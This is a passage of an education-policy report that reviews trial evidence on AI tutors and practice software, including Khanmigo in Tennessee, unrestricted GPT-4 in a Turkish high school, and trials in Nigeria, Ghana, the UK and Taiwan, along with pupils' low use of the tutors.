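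Uttar Pradesh offers the strongest evidence so far for the view that results depend on the school, because every school there had the same software. Yet Pratham's tutoring had extra time, an adult in the room and an experienced organisation, and it produced no gains when the material was too hard, so good organisation also needs suitable material. The after-school AI programme in Nigeria also had extra time and teachers present, so its gains cannot all be credited to the chatbot.

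The results from Gujarat support testing software before a rollout. A cheap program that followed the curriculum set pupils back within half a school year because local administrators changed the timetable, and only a comparison with other schools revealed the harm. The same evidence gives no reason to remove older practice software, which New York's rule mostly leaves in place.

It also suggests that New York's own pilots may fail to detect a real gain. Pupils can use Edia, the maths coach, for at most 20 minutes a week, or about 12 hours over a 36-week year. If Edia works as well per hour as Khan Academy does in American classrooms, pupils will gain about 0.06 SD, which a trial in a few dozen schools could easily miss.

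## Whether pupils use the AI tutors they are given

Practice software raises scores roughly in line with the time pupils spend on it, and most pupils spend very little when left to themselves. When the software includes an AI tutor, pupils can also do exercises all year without ever messaging the tutor. In the largest trial so far, schools got pupils to practise but could not get them to talk to the tutor.

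### The "5 percent problem"

In 2022 researchers at Khan Academy published a study of 99 school districts in which pupils who used its exercises as recommended gained 0.26 SD in maths. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) compares this with studies of three rival products, which found gains of 0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL. All four figures cover only pupils who used the product as recommended. For Khan Academy that means at least 30 minutes a week, and 4.7 percent of the pupils in its study used it that much. Horn's *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (2024) puts the share at roughly 5 percent for each of the four products.

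A district that buys such a program pays for everyone. If the 4.7 percent gained 0.26 SD and the other pupils gained nothing, the average gain across the district would be

$$0.047 \times 0.26 \approx 0.012 \text{ SD}.$$

The true average is probably somewhat higher, since a pupil who practises for 15 minutes a week learns something. But the 0.26 itself may be too high, because keen pupils practise more. Federal rules require schools that spend federal money for disadvantaged pupils to choose programs with evidence from at least 300 pupils, but they don't take into account what share of the pupils with access those 300 represent.

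Holt collected several explanations for the low use. The DreamBox researchers found that use depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences. Some programs also discourage pupils from seeking help. Stacy Marple, a researcher who observes classrooms, saw one that counted watching an explanatory video as a hint and took points off for it, so few pupils watched. Another program told a seventh-grader to "isolate the variable", and she clicked each possible answer because she didn't know what the question meant. A chatbot could have explained the phrase if she had asked.

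### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools

Oreopoulos and Low avoided the 5 percent problem by putting the software into lessons that pupils already had to attend. Hamilton County, the district around Chattanooga, gives pupils who are behind in maths a daily extra remedial class of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each of 18 middle schools, a lottery assigned one or two of the three grades to spend these classes on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. There were 53 grade-level groups, 28 with the program and 25 without.

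The district's maths test, MAP, determined which exercises each pupil started on. Pupils could open Khanmigo from an icon on the exercise page, next to a prominent "Tutor Me" button. Khan Academy had set up Khanmigo to withhold answers.

Pupils in the other grades continued with their usual remedial work. Four schools used no software for this, four used only software, and ten used a mixture. The most common programs were Waggle, IXL, Zearn and DeltaMath, none of which had a conversational tutor. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with the schools' usual remedial work, so it doesn't show how much Khanmigo adds to Khan Academy.

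Pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week on average, while the comparison pupils hardly used it. Those still attending remedial classes practised for 38 minutes, rising to 45 in the second year. Most American pupils practise far less, but 38 minutes is less than a third of the scheduled time. Schools cancelled or shortened classes for assemblies, tests and staff absences. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so the software replaced other remedial work rather than adding to it.

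#### The gains

The program raised maths scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term (interval about 0.1 to 2.4), enough to move a pupil from the 25th percentile to about the 26th. Over a school year, Oreopoulos and Low found a gain of 0.06 SD with both years combined and 0.08 SD in the second year alone. The first year's gain, 0.02 SD, was indistinguishable from zero. Practice time roughly doubled between the two years, which may explain the improvement, but the difference could also be due to chance.

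By the second year, many pupils had improved enough to leave the remedial classes, and the trial kept counting them. On average, pupils in the chosen grades spent 61 percent of their terms in the classes. Dividing by that share gives the effect of a full year of participation:

$$\frac{0.084}{0.61} \approx 0.14 \text{ SD}$$

In a Khan Academy post, Sal Khan wrote that he wanted to "anchor on" 0.14, which the post described as the gain of pupils who stayed in the classes all year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated that figure by scaling up the average for all pupils and did not measure those who stayed separately, so it is too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit. Scaling up the average also widens the margin of error, giving an interval from about 0.01 to 0.27.

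The gain is also uncertain because MAP was used both to measure it and to select the exercises, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. Tennessee's state exam has no such link to Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low registered the state exam as an equally important outcome before the trial and will add the results when they are final.

Even a small gain can justify the licence, which costs about $15 per pupil a year. The district was already paying staff to run the classes, so at 0.06 SD a year, each 0.1 SD costs about $25. Intensive human tutoring produces larger gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars per pupil. Even at $2,000 and 0.4 SD, each 0.1 SD would cost $500.

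### What pupils typed to the tutor

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to records of their exercises. Of these pupils, 96 percent messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil sent nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised. When the median pupil made a mistake during an exercise, they messaged Khanmigo only 17 percent of the time. The heaviest users, about one pupil in ten, did so at least half the time.

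When pupils did message Khanmigo after a mistake, they sent a median of three messages. Across all exercises, most of the messages required little thought:

| What the pupil sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| A question about the maths, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
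| "idk", a yes or no, or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

In one exchange, a pupil calculated the area of a triangle as 48. When Khanmigo asked how, the pupil typed only "6 x 8". Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle. The pupil answered in two words. In another exchange, Khanmigo asked what a pupil noticed about the rows and columns of a rectangle. The pupil demanded the answer, saying there was no point in doing the problem again after getting it wrong.

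The bare answers are hard to interpret because, as Oreopoulos and Low point out, they may show minimal effort or may be replies to a tutor that keeps asking short questions. A pupil who types "6 x 8" has still shown the tutor where the mistake is. It is clearer that pupils rarely started a mathematical conversation. The 563 pupils sent 94,485 messages in the year, and 14.5 percent of those is about 13,700, or 24 per pupil. The average pupil made a mistake in about 100 exercises over the same period.

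Pupils in Peru's one-to-one laptop programme used their laptops often, but mostly for games, music and writing. In Tennessee, the timetable kept pupils on their maths exercises, but each pupil still decided whether to ask for help.

It is less certain why pupils declined to use the tutor. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) attributes this to pupils trying to get answers out of Khanmigo and largely giving up on it when it refused. The logs fit this account, since they show pupils demanding answers. Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on people's habit, which economists see in other settings, of avoiding a small effort now even if it would benefit them later. If Barshay is right, the setting that stops pupils from cheating also removes the main reason many of them had for opening the tutor.

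### How much credit the tutor deserves

Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to structured practice at each pupil's level, partly because the gain per hour of practice in Tennessee, 0.0072 SD, is close to the 0.0047 SD that researchers had found for Khan Academy without AI. But the interval around the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to 0.015 SD, about three times the gain without AI. The study could easily have failed to detect a tutor that doubled what pupils learned from an hour of practice.

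Among pupils who had the program, scores at the end of term were 0.015 SD higher for each additional skill mastered per week. Pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but this link disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of skills mastered. The tutor may still have helped, because comparing pupils who mastered equally many skills hides any help the conversations gave in mastering them. Pupils also chose how much to chat, so those who were struggling may have chatted more.

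The best evidence that the tutor contributed little to the gain is how little pupils used it. Two dozen thoughtful messages in a year are unlikely to explain much of a gain spread across a whole grade. Oreopoulos and Low still cannot rule out that Khanmigo helped the pupils who used it seriously. Barshay's conclusion that the tutor "didn't add anything" may well be correct, but it is stronger than the trial can support.

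### An AI reading tutor for younger children

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 children, who were younger than the Khanmigo pupils. Unlike those pupils, many of the children never opened the tutor. One trial took place in after-school programmes for grades 1 to 5, and the other during the school day for grades 1 to 3. Schools were supposed to give every child at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks.

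Of the children who were meant to use the tutor on their own, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never did. Including those children, average use in the two districts was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week. The company that makes the tutor says children typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

The lottery assigned other children to a human helper, who met them in groups of two to five. In one district the helpers were programme staff, and in the other they were middle school pupils who were good at English. The helpers spent the first ten minutes of a session checking in with the children, kept them working on the tutor for 15 minutes, and then talked with them about it, but did not teach reading.

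This halved the children's scheduled time on the tutor, yet they used it more than the children working alone. In the after-school district, they used it one minute a week more (a difference that narrowly missed significance) and read 71 percent more stories. In the other district, they used it 4.4 minutes a week more and read 80 percent more stories. Reading scores did not improve. The estimated effects were −0.05 and −0.13 SD, with intervals that include both moderate gains and moderate losses.

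The null result is unsurprising because the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole programme in one district and 98 in the other. It is also weak evidence about whether the tutor teaches reading, because both groups had it. Testing the tutor itself would require a group without it and much more use.

The children may not have been the main obstacle. Those working alone used the tutor in only four or five weeks of the programme, but in those weeks they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26, close to the recommended amount, in the other. Children may have stopped because they disliked the tutor, or adults may have skipped the sessions. Results also varied a great deal between sites, which suggests that local organisation mattered. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* lists other possibilities, including that children preferred to ask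 a teacher.

*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, in LA School Report, quotes Susanna Loeb, one of the researchers, as saying that the field's biggest finding is that "the take-up is very low". Her Stanford centre, the National Student Support Accelerator, concluded in a 2026 brief that AI-led tutoring depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the quality of the software. The trials with human helpers support this only in part, because adding a person increased use but left it far below the recommended level.

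### Khan Academy's redesign

Khan Academy had seen the same problem, and disclosed in *Learning in the Open* (2026) that only around 15 percent of pupils with access to Khanmigo engage with it. The Tennessee figure of 96 percent is much higher partly because it counts anyone who ever sent a message. Sal Khan compared the first version to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to come over. "Some will; most won't", he said in an interview that WSB-TV reprinted. Pupils who did open the tutor often had little to tell it, and K-12 Dive reported that in many of Khan Academy's transcripts pupils simply typed "idk".

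After a pilot in selected districts, Khan Academy began moving all American teachers to a redesigned version in late June 2026. Khanmigo is now part of the exercise page. If a pupil asks for help before attempting a problem, it gives little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, it opens by itself and offers to work through the problem. It can also suggest reviewing an earlier skill the pupil has not mastered. Schools can switch Khanmigo off.

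Khan told Barshay that he also plans to let a second attempt made with the tutor's help after a mistake count towards pupils' correct answers. This would address the complaint of the Tennessee pupil who saw no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. It would also reward pupils for seeking help, whereas Marple observed them losing points for it. But pupils may click through the conversation just to get the credit.

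The published results so far come mostly from about 20 product tests that Khan Academy ran on its own tutor, Khanmigo, between October 2025 and April 2026. Khan Academy gave some pupils a changed version of the tutor and others the existing one, then checked whether they solved the next problem on the same skill without help. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the pupil's recent right and wrong answers improved this measure by 3.4 percent, and prompting the tutor to review earlier skills the pupil was missing improved it by 2.7 percent. Some changes, such as giving the tutor examples of different problem types, had no effect.

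The tests are large, with hundreds of thousands of conversations in each of these two, and they measure what a pupil can do alone. But they measure it on the next problem, minutes later, and only among pupils who were already talking to Khanmigo. The results therefore suggest that Khanmigo's help is improving, but it is still unclear whether the other 85 percent will accept it.

### Would pupils use a better tutor?

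A defender of AI tutors can fairly say that the product tested in Tennessee was old. Pupils had to start each conversation by typing into a text box, whereas newer models can speak, interpret drawings and remember earlier conversations. Oreopoulos and Low themselves consider it an open question whether such features would draw pupils in. The evidence differs by feature.

#### Memory, voice and pictures

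In another of the product tests, Khan Academy gave Khanmigo the plain text of all of a pupil's conversations about a skill from the previous 24 hours. Khan Academy's automated ratings of how actively pupils were thinking rose by 5 percent. An earlier attempt, which supplied only the current session in a format that was hard for the model to read, made no measurable difference. Like the other product tests, this one measured the quality of conversations that pupils had already begun.

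In Khanmigo's newer interactive diagrams, a pupil can drag a line on a graph and the tutor will respond to its new position. Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* (2026) reports "preliminary signs" of more engagement.

Schools have tried voice tutors for longer, but without logs like those from Tennessee. Amira, a reading tutor, listens to children read aloud. One mother in New Mexico told LA School Report that when her daughter stumbled over the word "usually", Amira prompted her to repeat and define it, although the girl knew what it meant and had only misread it. The girl's brother refused to use Amira at all. Mark Angel, Amira's chief executive, replied that many independent teams had tested the product and consistently found benefits. One family's experience does not refute that, but it shows that a child can ignore a talking tutor too. Parents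 in the family's district also objected to Amira's voice recordings, a problem text tutors do not have. The district switched the recordings off and said it would stop using Amira for tutoring.

#### Tutors that start the conversation

The case for more proactive tutors is better, though one early attempt was disappointing. On 29 January 2026, while the Tennessee trial was still running, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its window opened by default shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged the tutor, either after mistakes or in general, or in how many messages they sent. The following term had the largest gain of the trial, 0.07 SD, but the gains in the five terms were statistically indistinguishable.

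An open chat window is a weak prompt because it appears whether or not the pupil is stuck, and pupils can keep ignoring it. Pupils in Tennessee could finish every exercise without saying anything to Khanmigo. In the British trial of Google's LearnLM, by contrast, a chat opened when a pupil's wrong answer revealed a misconception. In Sierra Leone, Gemini had its own lesson time, and the lesson consisted of talking to it.

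The most direct test took place in the same Tennessee district. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a practice platform called NUMI and tried it with more than 6,000 middle school pupils during one maths lesson in late March 2026. Some pupils had an AI tutor beside the exercise, which nudged them to use it and avoided giving direct answers. Others had the same platform with videos and worked solutions but no AI, a comparison the Khanmigo trial lacked.

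A second lottery assigned half the pupils to watch part of a video and answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The others could move on after attempting one question. The researchers expected the stricter rule to give pupils a reason to want help. A pupil who gets the tutor to do one problem still has to solve the next one alone.

The three-in-a-row rule alone led pupils to attempt between four and five more questions in the first exercise, and raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points. It did not clearly raise scores on a test a week later. Pupils who had the AI tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake and needed fewer attempts to recover, especially when the rule applied.

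On the test a week later, pupils with both the rule and the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the material from the first exercise than pupils with the rule alone. They did no better on material they had not practised, as one would expect if the tutor caused the gain. The gain was only marginally significant, and Oreopoulos and colleagues call it modest, but it is still some of the best evidence that an AI tutor can add something to ordinary practice software. The study covered a single lesson, so it cannot show whether pupils would keep responding to the nudges after the novelty wore off, when most of Khanmigo's pupils had stopped responding.

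NUMI's tutor also slowed pupils down. In the first exercise, those with AI completed about one question fewer and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each. If the redesigned Khanmigo added the same 1.6 minutes every time a pupil made a mistake in an exercise, the tutoring would take about 2.7 hours over 100 such exercises a year. That is a quarter of the 10.8 hours that pupils in the Tennessee trial practised in its second year. Pupils would benefit only if they learned more from talking through those mistakes than from the extra exercises they could have done in that time.

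## Whether pupils learn more when tested without the AI tutor

NUMI's AI tutor helped pupils recover from mistakes, but a week later they were only slightly ahead. Pupils' work with help can be a poor guide to what they can do alone. Laptops hardly posed this problem, but a chatbot can do the whole exercise, so marks can rise during practice while the pupil learns less than usual. The school may find this out only from an exam.

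Psychologists had reason to expect this before chatbots existed. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) lists "desirable difficulties" among its principles of learning, meaning obstacles that lower a pupil's scores during practice but improve memory later. Kamar Samuels defended New York's restrictions on the same grounds, saying that struggle is learning. A tutor removes the difficulty if it supplies a step instead of asking the pupil to explain it.

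### Unrestricted GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known test of this risk, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a journal published in 2025. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In autumn 2023 the team worked with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 maths classes at one large high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic and solved examples on the board. Pupils then practised, and afterwards sat an exam on the same kinds of problem without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

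During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had hidden instructions, written with teachers, to give step-by-step hints and withhold the answer.

| Group | Practice score, compared with the textbook group | Exam score, compared with the textbook group |
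|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

These figures are percentages of the textbook group's score, not standard deviations. If that group had averaged 50 marks in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 41.5.

Judging by the chat logs, this seems to be because most pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, although it was right only 51 percent of the time. They wrongly believed they had learned as much as the textbook group. Pupils with GPT Tutor believed they had done better than the textbook group, when they had only matched it. A school that relied on pupils' opinions would have misjudged both tools, much as the opinions of Uruguay's head teachers made the laptop programme there look like a success.

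GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but pupils who more than doubled their practice scores with it learned no more than pupils with a textbook. It is unclear how much of the protection came from the hints, because GPT Tutor's instructions also contained the correct solutions, so it differed from GPT Base in accuracy as well as in what it would reveal.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models rarely get school algebra wrong. Pupils are therefore less likely to copy a wrong method, but they may copy more often because a chatbot that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check its work. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions, and the researchers think more advanced tutors could produce gains.

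### Practice problems pasted into chatbots

Researchers gave the Turkish pupils their chatbot, whereas *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same behaviour in ordinary use. It draws on 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an adaptive maths program that Americans use from fifth grade to college. Pupils could paste a text problem into the first version of ChatGPT in seconds, but could not easily do so with a problem built around a graph. The study compares the two kinds of problem before and after ChatGPT's release, a form of difference-in-differences.

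Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarise the results in a Stanford review of November 2026. After the release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on text problems, relative to graph problems. On later questions that they answered under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. Suppose a student would previously have got 70 percent of such questions right. The odds were 70 to 30, or 2.33, and a 25 percent fall takes them to 1.75, which is a success rate of

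$$\frac{1.75}{1 + 1.75} \approx 64\%.$$

The records do not show who used a chatbot, so anything else that made text problems harder relative to graph problems after late 2022 would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Pupils can now photograph a graph and send it to a chatbot, so chatbots also affect the comparison problems in recent data, and the method will understate any loss. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The company could gain or lose from the result, which reflects badly both on practice with ALEKS and on the free chatbots that compete with it.

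Rismanchian told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening "in writing, science, everything", but the data cover only maths. They still matter to districts that never buy an AI tutor, because much of the evidence that practice software raises scores comes from trials run when pupils had to do the problems themselves. Unsupervised practice may now raise scores less than those trials suggest.

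### When a chatbot helps students learn

Some newer experiments with ordinary chatbots have found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A lottery decided who could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a short test without help, and another about a week later. Students with access scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second.

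Both estimates have weaknesses. Students in the ChatGPT group broke the rules more often during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules during the test a week later, but the estimate from that test is less certain, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.44.

The logs show that most students asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Those who mainly had it write the essay for them handed in better essays that day, but lost the advantage when they wrote alone a week later. This fits the Turkish result, but it rests on about seven students. About half the students had access, about 70 percent of those used it, and 9 percent of the users relied on it mainly to do the work. Those seven or so also chose to use it that way, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

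Contractor and Reyes fixed the study time, and most students used all of it, but homework has no such limit. In a 2025 experiment by Barcaui, which Walker and colleagues include in their review, 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, 45 percent less than the 5.8 hours the others spent. On a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had worked without ChatGPT scored higher. The ChatGPT users' shorter study time may explain their lower scores, even if the chatbot's explanations were good. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, concluded that help from AI also makes people less persistent.

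The same chatbot could therefore help in a lesson, where a pupil who finishes early can be given another problem, but do harm at home, where the pupil can stop once the worksheet is full.

Newer experiments also complicate the case for hints. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Those who got the answer and an explanation at once did better on a later test than those who got encouragement and hints first. Fütterer and colleagues found that 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 learned about as much from an ordinary chatbot as from one that prompted them to use good study strategies. Walker and colleagues note that the successful tool in Turkey used guidance from teachers, whereas these tools used guidance from AI or general prompts about how to learn. Timing probably matters too. Cao's students got feedback after attempting an answer, while many of the Turkish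 pupils asked for the answer without attempting one.

Results from university courses are equally mixed. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools instructors designed for their own courses raised scores by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams that students mostly took in person on paper. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes an AI assistant that reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades.

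### Trials in schools that found gains

Four trials with secondary pupils or younger children found gains on questions that pupils answered without the tutor. The trials differed considerably in what they compared the tutor with.

| Trial | Length | Comparison group | Test | Gain | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, Microsoft Copilot | 6 weeks, after school | Pupils without the sessions | Paper test of English | 0.23 SD | World Bank |
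| Ghana, Rori | 8 months, two half-hours a week | Ordinary maths lessons only | Maths test | 0.37 SD | Researchers, some from Rori's developer |
| UK, LearnLM on Eedi | 7 weeks | Hints written in advance | First question on the next topic | 66% correct against 56% | Google and Eedi |
| Taiwan, GPT-4o Python tutor | 5 months | Same tutor, problems in a fixed order | Certification exam | 0.15 SD | Chung and colleagues |

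#### Nigeria and Ghana

In the World Bank trial, De Simone and colleagues offered pupils two 90-minute sessions a week. The often-quoted gain of 0.31 SD is from a test that also covered AI and digital skills, which the comparison pupils had not been taught. The gain in English alone was 0.23 SD. Pupils in the programme also did better in their schools' end-of-year exams, which covered far more than the sessions had, so the gains were not limited to the researchers' own test.

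However, the programme gave pupils about 18 hours of extra English with teachers present, so the chatbot cannot take all the credit.

Pupils using Rori in Ghana also had an extra hour of maths a week. The trial covered about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. It lasted much longer than the Nigerian one, so it is more useful to a school planning for a year. But as in the Nigerian trial, an extra hour a week of conventional practice might have produced some of the gain, which was 0.37 SD in Ghana.

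#### The supervised tutor in five UK schools

Google and Eedi's trial is a better test of the tutor because both groups had the same lesson time. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked through short maths units. The trial randomly assigned 91 of them to receive prewritten hints after a mistake and 74 to receive a live chat. It also randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or the AI model LearnLM.

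When pupils retried a question immediately after getting help, those with LearnLM got it right 93 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those with prewritten hints. On the first question of the next topic, which they answered before getting any help, the LearnLM group got 66 percent right and the hints group 56 percent. The advantage shrank from about 28 percentage points to 10 within a single sitting, so an evaluation that stopped at the retry would have found an advantage almost three times as large.

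Pupils also did 5.5 points better on the next topic after tutoring by LearnLM than after tutoring by a human, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so this difference could be due to chance. Each pupil in the chat group met both kinds of tutor, and some human tutors said they had picked up techniques from LearnLM, which would make any difference between the two harder to detect. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes a different study, in which AI maths tutoring was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one teaching by a person.

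Seventeen qualified teachers checked every message from LearnLM before a pupil saw it, and they edited or rewrote about a quarter of the messages. Only five of the 3,617 drafts contained factual errors. The teachers most often made edits because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. The trial did not test what would happen if a district used LearnLM without these teachers, and impatient pupils might then close the chat.

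Eedi and Google have since run a larger trial. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils in 10 schools, 12 weeks of use and an independent test, STAR Maths, instead of questions on Eedi's own platform. One group gets prewritten material, one a human tutor, one an AI tutor, and one an AI tutor that also has information about the pupil's past work. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but had not published them by early December. The results will not show how well the AI tutor works without supervision, because human tutors again check every AI message.

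#### Choosing the next problem

In Taiwan, Chung and colleagues gave the same AI tutor to all 770 high school pupils in a Python course. Software chose each problem for some pupils based on their behaviour, while the others worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. Pupils whose problems were chosen by the software scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification exam taken without AI.

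Since both groups could talk to the tutor, the gain comes from the order of the problems. Mindspark was adapting the order of its exercises before language models arrived. Walker and colleagues report that greater engagement may explain the gain, since the number and difficulty of the problems apparently do not. The result is good evidence that AI can improve practice software, but it doesn't show how much pupils learn from talking to the tutor.

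### What Stanford's reviewers found

By the end of June 2026, Walker and colleagues had found 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in the earlier Stanford review. Forty-two of them concern pupils or students. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and many tested science or programming. The reviewers found that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but neither use helps consistently.

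Five of the new studies cover pupils in American schools, where there had been none:

- Rismanchian and colleagues' analysis of ALEKS found a loss.
- The NUMI trial found no overall gain on its delayed test, despite the small gain on practised material.
- In a laboratory-style trial, 58 high school students learned more neuroscience from an interactive AI version of a textbook than from a static one, and were still ahead three to seven days later.
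- Two studies by Schechter and colleagues followed sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool, in ordinary English lessons. Pupils scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state exam and 10.5 points higher on Texas's than similar pupils without it.

The Coursemojo results are the closest to what a district wants to know, because they cover thousands of pupils and use state exams. But they are quasi-experiments with 12 and 13 schools, and the Catalan and Uruguayan laptop studies showed how much such estimates can depend on the comparison. In Texas, pupils who used Coursemojo did no better than others on a different test, MAP.

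The reviewers found no evidence yet on whether gains last in the long term. The gains that researchers followed up were still visible three days to a week later. This shows that the pupils had not simply copied an answer, but schools need pupils to remember fractions when they reach algebra the following year.

Walker and colleagues list several trials in which an AI tutor did no better than a textbook, static materials or ordinary practice software. Among 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only discussed it with a chatbot, although the pupils preferred the chatbot.

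### From short trials to ordinary schools

Contractor and Reyes estimate an average effect of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. A district should expect a smaller effect from a rollout, mostly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the AI.

First, the programmes in Nigeria and Ghana added hours, while most districts will use a tutor in lessons they already teach. For those districts, the relevant gain is how much more pupils learn with the tutor than from the work it replaces. In Tennessee's remedial classes, that gain was less than 0.1 SD.

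Adults supported the pupils in these trials, with 17 tutors on call for 74 pupils in the UK and teachers closely involved in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Short trials also benefit from novelty, which wears off over a year of ordinary use.

The measured gain also depends on the test. Researchers often test exactly what the tutor taught, and gains are smaller on broad exams. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomized trials of all kinds of education programmes, in which the median effect on standardized tests was 0.10 SD. Gains can also fade before the final exam, as in two longer university trials in the Stanford review. In an online economics course in Türkiye with 28,833 students, personalised AI messages modestly raised midterm scores but not final exam scores. In an American mathematics course, a semester with an AI tutor improved homework but made no significant difference to scores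 on exams taken without it.

In the Turkish study's controlled conditions, pupils with GPT Tutor could not switch to GPT Base. Most pupils with a phone can open a similar chatbot, and may do so if their tutor refuses to give answers. A district could therefore pay for a tutor as careful as GPT Tutor and get results closer to those of GPT Base.

The same fact is also the best argument for expecting more from a rollout than the trials suggest. Most trials compare a tutor with a textbook or ordinary lessons, but many pupils already do their homework with an unrestricted chatbot. For them, a tutor that teaches no better than a textbook would still be an improvement. The size of the improvement depends on whether they would switch, which none of the four school trials in the table measured.

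Trials planned for 2026–27 should provide better evidence. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial of Eedi's tutor during that school year, with about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes and STAR Maths as the main test. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that funds classroom trials, plans three studies for spring and summer 2027 on whether pupils learn less when they rely on AI to think for them. The first will compare Gemini's tutoring mode with usual maths homework for six weeks. The second will compare revision with a guided chatbot, with a standard chatbot and without AI, then test pupils unaided one or two weeks later. The third will test pupils on biology about three weeks after they study it with or without AI.

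## Who gains and who falls behind

An average gain doesn't show which pupils gained. A tutor that raises average scores by 0.1 SD may have helped every pupil a little, or helped only the strongest third, by 0.3 SD. Several of the best studies suggest that the weakest or poorest pupils can gain the least, although supporters of both laptops and AI tutors expected them to gain the most. Nicholas Negroponte wanted to give laptops to children in poor countries, and Sal Khan expects AI tutors to narrow the gap between rich and poor.

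### Gaps in access, use and benefit

Giving every pupil a laptop or a login closes the gap in *access*, but not the gaps in *use* or *benefit*. Some pupils do more schoolwork with the tool than others, which is a gap in use. There is a gap in benefit when two pupils spend an hour on the same exercise but learn different amounts, perhaps because only one of them can follow the explanation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that pupils from richer families practise with an AI tutor for 12 hours a year and gain 0.005 SD an hour. Pupils from poorer families practise for 6 hours and gain 0.004 SD an hour. The two groups gain

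$$12 \times 0.005 = 0.060 \quad \text{and} \quad 6 \times 0.004 = 0.024 \text{ SD}.$$

Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown by 0.036 SD. It would have grown by 0.060 SD if only the richer families had the tutor. Giving everyone the tutor therefore widens the gap compared with nobody having one, but by less than leaving families to buy it. Khan argues that richer families will find AI tutoring whatever schools do, so he is comparing giving it to everyone with leaving families to buy it.

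If unsupervised use lowers what pupils learn, as unrestricted use of GPT-4 did in the Turkish high school, access to AI tutors could even leave poorer pupils worse off than before. Research on home computers shows how likely this is, because schools don't supervise how pupils use them.

### Home computers in Romania, North Carolina and California

#### Romania's vouchers

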